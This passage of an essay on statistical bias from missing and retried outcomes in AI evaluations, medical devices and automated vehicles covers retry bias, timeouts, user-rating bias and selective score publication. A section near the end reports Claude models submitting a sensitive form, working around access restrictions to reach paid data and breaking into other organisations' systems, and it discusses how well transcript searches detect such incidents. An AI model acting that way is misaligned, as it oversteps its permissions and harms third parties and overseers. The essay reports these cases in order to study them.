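| 1 | 60.0% | 67.1% | 65.6% to 67.8% |
| 2 | 57.3% | 67.1% | 66.8% to 67.2% |
| 3 | 56.1% | 67.1% | 67.0% to 67.1% |
| No limit | 55.0% | 67.1% | 67.1% |

The last column shows that retries can make a wrong rate look certain. Before any retries, the worst-case bounds include the true rate of 60%. After one retry they exclude it, because the calculation treats only the runs still missing as unknown. It counts about 127 of the 150 unknown outcomes as known, although the results recorded for them come from the retries.

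DeepSeek's engineers ran into this problem in training, where their models generate large numbers of practice responses. *DeepSeek-V4* calls it "mathematically incorrect" to restart interrupted responses from scratch, because short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the retained responses become too short on average. It suggests resuming from the log or restarting with the same random seed. Restarting with the same seed reproduces the interrupted response only if the software gives identical output every time, which DeepSeek engineered its own software to do but most evaluators cannot count on.

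Grabowski, in *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*, measured the size of the effect. One of DeepSeek's models responded 100,000 times to a request to write its choice of a one-line poem, a haiku, a limerick or a novel chapter. Grabowski then simulated random interruptions that stopped 10% of the responses, and retried those until they finished. The interruptions stopped 31% of the chapters but only about 7% of the haikus. After the retries, the average length was 19.2% lower, and the share of novel chapters had fallen from 11.5% to 8.9%. The formula above predicts almost the same drop, to 8.8%.

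The experiment is about length, but length is often related to correctness. Li and Huang's models wrote more before wrong answers than before right ones. Suppose one call to the provider in a thousand fails, and that runs that would solve a task take 50 calls while runs that wouldn't take 200. Then 95% of the first group complete, but only 82% of the second. If the true success rate is 60%, retrying the crashed runs gives a measured rate of 63.5%.

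Evaluators can easily avoid this bias by repeating the failed call instead of the whole run. The agent then waits a few seconds and carries on from the same point. Most software for calling models repeats failed calls automatically, so evaluators have to consider a re-run only when the repeated calls fail too.

### Checking for retry bias

UK AISI warns Inspect's users that retries risk "distribution shift". For example, if an agent has a bug that only certain kinds of input trigger, Inspect would "re-roll" those inputs more often, which could give them a higher chance of success. UK AISI advises anyone who turns on retries to check afterwards that the results of retried samples do not differ significantly from the rest.

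The warning is sound, but the check can raise a false alarm or miss a real error. For tasks A and B, about 26% of the retried runs succeed, compared with 66% of the runs that completed the first time, yet the overall rate is correct because it includes the retries. For the single task, retried and unretried runs both succeed 67.1% of the time, so the check finds nothing, although the rate is seven points too high.

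Comparing retried and unretried runs of the same task avoids the false alarm and can reveal other faults, such as files from the first attempt that help the second. But it cannot detect crashes that depend on how the run was going. To detect those, the evaluator has to compare crashed runs with completed runs of the same task at the same stage, for example by counting how many tests the agent's code passes after 20 steps. This requires keeping the logs of crashed runs after replacing those runs.

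Some evaluators try to prevent the bias by repeating completed cases along with the interrupted ones. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on blocks of 25 games from ARC-AGI-3 and restarted the whole block if any game failed for technical reasons that the agent could not recover from. According to the paper, a struggling agent plays for longer, which gives it more time to be interrupted, so replacing only the interrupted games would raise the scores.

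If games fail independently, this rule does not help. A block counts only if all 25 games complete, so its games are as biased toward success as games retried alone. With the completion rates of the single task above, the accepted blocks would again show a success rate of 67.1%. Only one block in 58 would be complete, so the evaluator would have to run far more games to get this same result.

The rule does help when one event stops many games at once. If the computer restarts in the middle of a block, the quick games have finished and the slow ones have not. Replacing only the unfinished games would keep the quick successes and give the slow games a second chance. Rerunning the whole block removes that advantage. The study used its rule only once, after a computer restart of this kind.

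A follow-up, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), applied the same rule and replaced five batches. In three of them, some tasks never began because a container took too long to start. In a fourth, the model service ran out of capacity before the agent's first move in a game. These failures happened before the agent had done anything, so they could not have depended on how well it was doing. Re-running only the affected tasks in those four batches would probably have been just as accurate and used less compute.

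### Samples that never finish

Some runs fail however often the evaluator repeats them. When an evaluation process ends early, Inspect by default marks unfinished samples as cancelled and runs them again on the next retry. UK AISI notes that this can go on forever with agents, because a few samples hang, someone kills the process, and the same samples hang again. Recording the hung samples as errors ends the loop. A separate setting limits how many samples can be recorded this way, for instance to a tenth of those expected, so that an evaluation isn't treated as finished when a provider outage stopped most of its samples.

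The samples still missing after retries are a selected group. In the example with tasks A and B, almost all of the runs still missing after three retries are from task B, the harder one, so dropping them gives a success rate of 56.1% instead of 55%. Reporting worst-case bounds for the missing runs is safer. Here the bounds are 54.4% to 57.5%, and they are valid because crashes in this example are independent of success within each task.

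Two recent protocols avoid quietly dropping such cases. *ThunderSync* (2026), a study of faster training for agents, treats the whole evaluation as incomplete if a task stays unavailable. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which measures how much written instructions help agents, reports the affected combination of model and settings as "not comparable" if infrastructure failures persist.

### Which failures should get a second attempt

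Every re-run of a failed attempt gives the model another chance to succeed, so it matters which failures are re-run. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on maintaining servers and networks, re-runs an attempt only if anything goes wrong before the agent starts work. Once the agent has started, the benchmark grades whatever the agent leaves behind, so an agent cannot get a second attempt by breaking its own environment. If the damage prevents the grading software from running, the attempt scores zero.

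This is a good rule for damage that the agent causes. It is less fair when a server fails halfway through for unrelated reasons, since the agent then gets a poor grade anyway.

*HippoCamp* (2026), a test of agents that search a person's files, has a more generous rule. It retries empty answers, unreadable answers and runs that hit a hard time limit, but never wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 20% wrongly, and times out on the other 20%, with the same chances on every question. If timeouts count as failures, the model scores 60%. If the evaluator retries every timeout until the model answers, the model scores 60 / 80, or 75%, the same as if the evaluator had dropped the timeouts.

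The decision to re-run should also not depend on the score. If the standard deviation between whole runs is 1.5 points, an evaluator who runs the test twice and publishes the better result raises the reported score by about 0.85 points on average. *Async-RBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle several tasks at once, therefore allows re-runs only for documented infrastructure faults and never picks the best of several valid attempts. *Accelerate Bench* chooses each replacement run in advance and uses its result "whatever it is".

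A finished table of results may not show how many replacement runs went into it. In the first version of *Accelerate Bench*, eight agents attempted 32 tasks three times each, and all 768 places in the table have a score. But 345 runs broke off, 215 of them because calls to the model kept failing, and the evaluators had to replace or continue runs to fill the table. The paper breaks down the discarded runs, so readers can see how much the scores rely on second attempts.

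*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) records each re-run beside the original result it replaces, along with the reason for the replacement. A reader who disagrees with the rule for replacing results can then restore the originals.

### More time or memory

If a run stops because it reached a limit, repeating it under the same limit may end the same way. Giving it more time or memory changes the quantity being estimated, as Anthropic's experiment with memory limits showed.

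*CheckerBench* (2026) shows how much a time limit can matter. It asks agents to write programs that detect faults in code, and its evaluators used existing runs to work out what each agent had finished by different times. Across 21 combinations of model and software, the success rate was 7.2% at 10 minutes, 26.1% at 30 and 32.3% at 50. All three rates come from the same runs, so the differences between them are not due to chance.

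A time limit can also change how systems rank in an evaluation. *Benchmarks as Software* tested OpenAI's models in two harnesses, which are programs that give a model its tools. Under Terminal-Bench's normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in one called Terminus-2. When the limits were 32 times as long, that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower. That should matter to an evaluator who wants to know what an agent can do within an hour, but not to one who wants to know what it can do at all.

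The worst option is to give extra time only to the runs that timed out. Suppose half of an agent's runs on a task finish within 30 minutes, and 80% of those succeed. The other half need longer, and 20% of those would succeed if allowed to finish.

| What the evaluator does | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Keeps the 30-minute limit and counts timeouts as failures | 40% |
| Gives every run as long as it needs | 50% |
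| Keeps the finished runs and restarts the others with no limit | 65% |

The 65% is higher than the success rate under either limit. A restarted run has a fresh 50% chance of being quick, so quick runs end up over-represented. Resuming the slow runs instead would have given the correct 50%, as long as the agent did not know about the limit. But Terminal-Bench 3.0 tells agents how long they have, and an agent that expects 30 minutes may plan its work differently from one that expects eight hours.

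Terminal-Bench's version numbers now tell users what a change to the benchmark requires. In a version such as 4.0.0, each of the three numbers has a meaning:

| Number that changes | Typical change to the benchmark | What happens to old runs |
|---|---|---|
| First | New tasks, new instructions, different time or memory limits | Evaluators run the agents again |
| Second | Corrections to the tests or to an AI grader | Evaluators regrade the saved work |
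| Third | Documentation, or repairs that do not affect the agent | Evaluators reuse the old results |

Terminal-Bench explains that its release was numbered 4.0 rather than 3.1 because it changed the resource limits and removed tasks. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. The new limits require new runs, whereas removing tasks would only require recalculating scores without them. As with the choice between a re-run and a regrade, if a change could have affected what the agent did, the saved work is from a different test and the agent needs to be run again.

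Running agents again also requires the provider to still offer the same model. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) had to abandon a planned re-run when a provider replaced the model but kept its name.

### An accounting of 1,000 tasks

An evaluator runs an agent once on each of 1,000 tasks. The grader returns 880 verdicts, of which 132 are failures. Of the other 120 runs, 20 end in a refusal, 30 hit the time limit, 50 crash, and 20 finish but get an unreadable grade. The complete-case failure rate is 132 / 880, or 15.0%.

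The evaluator must first define the target quantity. If that quantity is how often a user would fail to get a finished task within the time limit, refusals and timeouts count as failures rather than missing outcomes. That leaves 70 outcomes unknown. The evaluator regrades the 20 responses with unreadable grades, finding 6 failures, and then re-runs the 50 crashed tasks once under the same limits. Five crash again, and the other 45 produce verdicts, 18 of them failures.

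| | Known failures | Unknown outcomes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 132 of 880 | Left out | 15.0% |
| Refusals and timeouts counted as failures | 182 of 1,000 | 70 | 18.2% to 25.2% |
| After the regrade | 188 of 1,000 | 50 | 18.8% to 23.8% |
| After the re-runs | 206 of 1,000 | 5 | 20.6% to 21.1% |

The complete-case rate is below every range in the table, mainly because it excludes the 50 refusals and timeouts. Regrading narrows the range with little risk because it uses the responses the agent actually gave.

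The re-runs narrow the range much more, to between 20.6% and 21.1%, but that range is correct only if, within each task, crashes were unrelated to how the run was going. If they were related, the 45 new verdicts are little evidence of how the 50 crashed runs would have ended. The failure rate could then be as high as 23.8% (238 in 1,000) if all 50 were heading for failure, or as low as 18.8% if all 50 were about to succeed, which could happen if only the correct approach needed a lot of memory.

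The 23.8% is an extreme, but the true rate could plausibly be close to it. If these tasks had the completion rates from the earlier example, 95% for runs that would succeed and 70% for runs that would fail, the 40% failure rate in the re-runs would imply that about 84% of the crashed runs would have failed. That would mean 42 failures instead of the 18 observed in the re-runs, and an overall failure rate of 23.0%.

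The logs of the crashed runs can narrow the range again. Suppose they show that 20 of the 50 containers crashed before the agent's first action. The evaluator re-runs those 20 tasks, and all of them complete, with 8 failures. Those crashes cannot have depended on how the run was going, so the evaluator can use the new verdicts. The other 30 outcomes remain unknown, so the failure rate is between 19.6% and 22.6%.

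## Where a case cannot be run again

When an outcome depends on a person, a moment or a system that is no longer available, an AI evaluator is in much the same position as a registry and cannot recover a missing outcome by running the case again. An evaluator can resend a customer's question to a chatbot, but the customer never reads the new reply and so cannot react to it. Nobody can repeat a crash at a road junction under the same conditions, and once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer test it.

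### Which users leave a rating

Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 customer-service conversations at a consumer-goods company, some with a chatbot and some by telephone. Customers rated only 537 of them (6%). To learn about the rest, Hong and Potteiger had an AI model, GPT-4.1, read the transcripts and estimate each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. Its estimates averaged 3.62 for the rated conversations and 2.91 for the unrated ones, which suggests that satisfied customers were more likely to leave a rating. (The paper also gives 2.91 as the average for all conversations, but including the rated ones should raise it to about 2.95.)

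Both averages are the model's estimates, so comparing them assumes that the model makes the same errors in rated and unrated conversations, much as with a shadow variable. Where customers had left a rating in the chat, the model's average error was close to zero. But it was off by two points or more in 83 of those conversations, often because it gave a low score for an unsolved problem when the customer was content to have been passed to someone who could help. If unrated conversations ended that way more often, the true gap is smaller than the estimated 0.71 points. Hong and Potteiger, whose company sells this kind of analysis, accept that the size of the gap is uncertain but have no doubt about its direction.

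In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco (2026) assume the bias runs in the opposite direction. They expect users of AI products to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down mostly when something has gone wrong. To test a correction against a known satisfaction rate, they simulated users from 20,000 AI replies that GPT-4 had already scored from 1 to 10, and treated a score of 7 or more as a satisfied user. By that standard, 62.5% of the simulated users were satisfied.

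They then grouped the replies by topic and hid most of the verdicts. Depending on the topic, between 2% and 12% of satisfied users left feedback, and dissatisfied users were more likely to, by a factor that also varied by topic. The correction is a statistical model that estimates, for each topic, the share of satisfied users and how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. It starts from a rough expectation that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to.

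| Largest response rate of dissatisfied users, relative to satisfied ones | Error of the plain average | Error after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 times | 18.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 times | 36.3 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 times | 43.0 points | 12.9 points |

At the 10-times setting, four versions of the model without these expectations missed the true rate by 22 to 33 points. The expectations help when they are right. In the first row, where satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the correction did worse than no correction because it adjusted for an expected bias that was not there.

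More feedback would not remove the need for such expectations. For each topic, the company sees two numbers, the thumbs-up and the thumbs-down, but the model has three unknowns. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. Each row below fits those counts exactly:

| Users who were satisfied | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
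| 40% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 62.5% | 6.4% | 16.0% |

In the first row, satisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to respond as dissatisfied users, which might be the case at Hong and Potteiger's company. In the last row, dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to respond, as Morandi and Viswanathan expect. The same feedback could therefore come from a product that satisfies a fifth of its users or nearly two thirds of them.

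Morandi and Viswanathan say that a company can set the expected response rates from its own feedback counts, though they acknowledge that this still requires guessing the satisfaction rate. In their example, 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down. If 70% of users are satisfied, dissatisfied users are 4.7 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. If only 30% are satisfied, dissatisfied users are slightly less likely to respond. They think their expectations are wide enough to cover this range, but the range includes bias in both directions.

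The method also left out 49% of the replies because it could not assign them to a topic. In a real product, those might well be replies to the unusual requests that go wrong most often.

The two papers are compatible because they concern different products, and Morandi and Viswanathan built the direction of bias into their simulation. But a company that used the Cisco correction for a service like the one Hong and Potteiger studied would move its estimate further from the truth. A safer way to find the direction of the bias is the registries' method of contacting a random sample of the users who left no rating. The company has to contact them soon, while they still remember the conversation, and some will not answer that request either.

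### What a count of reports leaves out

User ratings at least come with a known total, because the company knows how many conversations took place. Reports of accidents and malfunctions often lack even that. The number of reports a product receives is

reports = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports

Suppose device A has 50 reports and device B has 10. Hospitals have used A a million times and reported half of its failures, so it failed 100 times, or once in 10,000 uses. They have used B only 20,000 times and reported a tenth of its failures, so it also failed 100 times. That is once in 200 uses, or 50 times A's failure rate, even though B has fewer reports.

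Worst-case bounds can be calculated from a registry, which shows how many patients have no outcome, but not from reports alone, which show neither the total number of uses nor the number of unreported failures. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such data can be accurate and useful for spotting problems but still provide no basis for comparing products.

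The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a public database of adverse events involving medical devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports (63%). (Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98%, but the four largest product types in their table account for 82%.) They warn against concluding that these two products are poor. The database does not show how often people use them, and their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

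The reports are also incomplete. About a third give no date for the event, and none gives its location. Two are classified as deaths, but according to their text, either the device was not the cause or nothing suggested that it was.

The number of unreported failures is hard to measure, but there are some signs that it is large. According to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, FDA guidance requires manufacturers to report failures but makes reporting optional for doctors, nurses and patients. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, which covers medical devices of all kinds, about 45% of health professionals had encountered an adverse event and about 17% had ever reported one. The two percentages come from partly different sets of surveys, and the surveys' results varied widely, so they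 give only a rough idea of the gap.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for reports on 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled. They found no matching report in the FDA's database for 29 of the 43, and 22 of those had no match among safety notices from 18 European countries either. An analyst who judged devices by their reports would therefore have seen no sign of trouble in half of the recalled ones. Not all of these are cases of under-reporting, because a manufacturer can find a fault in its own tests before it harms anyone, and a search by device name can miss reports.

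*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, found no single estimate of AI-related harm in healthcare that has a denominator. To produce one, hospitals would have to count how often they use each system and check a random sample of those uses for unreported failures.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

When automated vehicles are compared with human drivers, much of the under-reporting is of human drivers' crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, explains that US operators of automated vehicles must report crashes far too minor for most drivers to report to the police. Human drivers often settle a dented bumper privately. If human drivers have five crashes per million miles and report two, while an automated fleet has three and reports all of them, the records will show the automated fleet crashing more often.

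In *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes*, Morando (2025) estimated how many minor crashes are missing from a US database that includes a crash only if a tow truck removed at least one car, so gentle collisions rarely appear. Morando looked at rear-end crashes without injuries and assumed that impact speeds follow an exponential distribution, with many gentle impacts and few hard ones, and that the chance of being recorded rises with speed along an S-shaped curve. By fitting both curves to the recorded crashes, Morando estimated that 77% of the vehicles in such crashes were missing, or about 3.8 million in one year.

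Many of those 3.8 million vehicles were in police records but not in this database. Adding the 1.2 million vehicles in the database gives a total of about 5 million. The police recorded about 2.2 million vehicles in such crashes that year, so an estimated 56% were unknown to them. The estimate depends on the assumed exponential distribution, which the recorded crashes cannot confirm at the low speeds where most data are missing. Morando advises using the figure cautiously until someone has validated it.

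A fair comparison therefore has to exclude automated-vehicle crashes that would have gone unrecorded if a human had been driving. Jang tried five definitions of a crash serious enough to count. Between 103 and 295 of the 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 qualified, depending on the definition, so the choice of definition alone could change a crash rate almost threefold.

Company practice also affects the count. Operators tow even undamaged vehicles if they cannot resume driving themselves, so a tow does not always mean the crash was serious. When Jang counted every tow, crashes while reversing made up about ten times as large a share of automated crashes as of human ones, but no reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

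Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which few operators publish. Jang compares types of crash instead, so mileage cancels out, as does under-reporting if it is equal for every type. Crashes that involved turning across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share), and so did crashes that involved no other vehicle. This shows how the mix of crashes differs, but not how often the vehicles crash, since a fleet could have the same mix as human drivers and crash twice as often.

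### Failures that nobody notices

A failure has to be detected before anyone can report it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one type of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the effects were minimal, but this covers only the cases it has "identified to date".

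How many cases a company identifies depends on where and how it looks. An earlier Anthropic report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, but it missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff discovered that set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

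Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That result is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to measure how reliable the search is. A search that detects only half of all such incidents would find all four about one time in 16. The four may also be easier to detect than others, since earlier searches had already found them.

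Re-running these cases would be a poor way to check them, because repeating the action on the live website could do further harm and a model might behave differently on an imitation. The transcripts still exist, though, so Anthropic can search them again with a better method, just as an evaluator can regrade saved work. People could also read a random sample, but this works badly for rare events. If they read 3,000 transcripts and found no incidents, the rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as one in 1,000, or about 480,000 incidents in 481 million transcripts.

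A more practical check is to add artificial transcripts of known incidents and count how many the search finds. If it finds 80 of 100, four detected real incidents suggest about five in total. That estimate holds only if the planted incidents are as hard to find as the real ones, but people can only imitate failures they have thought of.

### Patients whose images cannot be graded

Diagnostic AI systems often cannot give a result because a photograph is too dark or blurred. A clinic can take another photograph while the patient is still there, but researchers who notice the missing result months later cannot.

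The best-known example is the trial of IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Experts at a reading centre provided a reference diagnosis for 852 of them, and IDx-DR returned a result for 819 of those, or 96.1%.

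The trial reported the 96.1% figure separately and calculated accuracy from the 819 patients it included. Of these, 198 had the disease and IDx-DR detected it in 173, a sensitivity of 87.4%. The published figure of 87.2% also adjusts for the trial's deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients. If just six of the 81 excluded patients had disease that the system would have missed, sensitivity would be 173 in 204, or 84.8%, below the trial's goal of 85%.

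The excluded patients may well differ from the others, because advanced retinopathy can cause bleeding inside the eye, which clouds the photograph and can make it ungradable.

How to count the 33 patients who had a reference diagnosis but no result from IDx-DR depends on what is being measured. If the measure is how often the system recognises the disease, a diseased patient with an ungradable image counts as a failure or a missing outcome. If it is how often diseased patients get to see a specialist, the same patient may count as a success, provided the clinic refers everyone whose image is ungradable. The other 48 patients had no reference diagnosis, so nobody can say whether the system was right about them, even if its own images were clear.

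Ordinary clinics can lose many more images than a trial does. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system for the same disease in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because of the lighting in the clinics. An accuracy rate that covers only the gradable images would leave out about a fifth of the photographs these clinics took.

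### Models that outsiders can no longer test

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then repeat a test years later, if the evaluator has also published the tasks, the grading program and the settings. Most leading models run only on a provider's servers, so outsiders can repeat a test only until the provider retires the model or replaces it under the same name.

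After a model is withdrawn, an evaluator can regrade its saved replies but cannot collect new ones to fill gaps. If Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, for example, its two unreadable replies in Epstein's test could not be replaced. If Epstein had also deleted the saved replies, nobody could regrade them after finding a mistake in the answer key.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so nobody can measure how that fleet drives now, but analysts can still use its saved crash records. In the federal files, Waymo describes the operator of a driverless car as "None", but Cruise always entered a remote operator. Jang found that counting only "None" as driverless gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Because the filings survive, Jang could also count cars with a remote operator, which added 120 crashes. Calculating a crash rate for Cruise would also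 require mileage that it did not publish, and no new filing can supply it.

Some models are never available to outsiders. The fourth incident that Anthropic found involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can test the released version, but it may have had further training, so their results are only indirect evidence about the early one.

### Scores that developers keep to themselves

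A developer can also run a test and not publish the result. Outsiders can fill this gap by running the test themselves if both the model and the test are available. They cannot do this when the unpublished score belongs to an internal version, and they may not know that the score exists.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented one case on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Many developers cite its ranking. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

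Publishing only the best score from 27 versions raises the score even if every version is equally good, and by more than publishing the better of two runs. If chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 27 will be about three points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. A developer can separate chance from quality by testing the chosen version again on fresh votes and publishing the second score, whatever it is.

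How common selective publication is on other benchmarks is hard to say, because most of the evidence is in developers' own files. Medical devices give a hint of what silence can mean. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had reported no safety assessment for 71.8% of AI devices. Ren and colleagues compared recalls with what was known about each device's clinical testing:

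| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |

The devices with no information had almost the same recall rate as those without a study, and nearly three times the rate of those with one. Other differences between the devices may explain much of that gap. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for these, the risk of recall was 1.39 times as high for devices with no information as for those with a study, and the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, which would mean no difference. A buyer who assumes that an unreported result resembles the published ones may therefore be too optimistic, though these data cannot show by how much.
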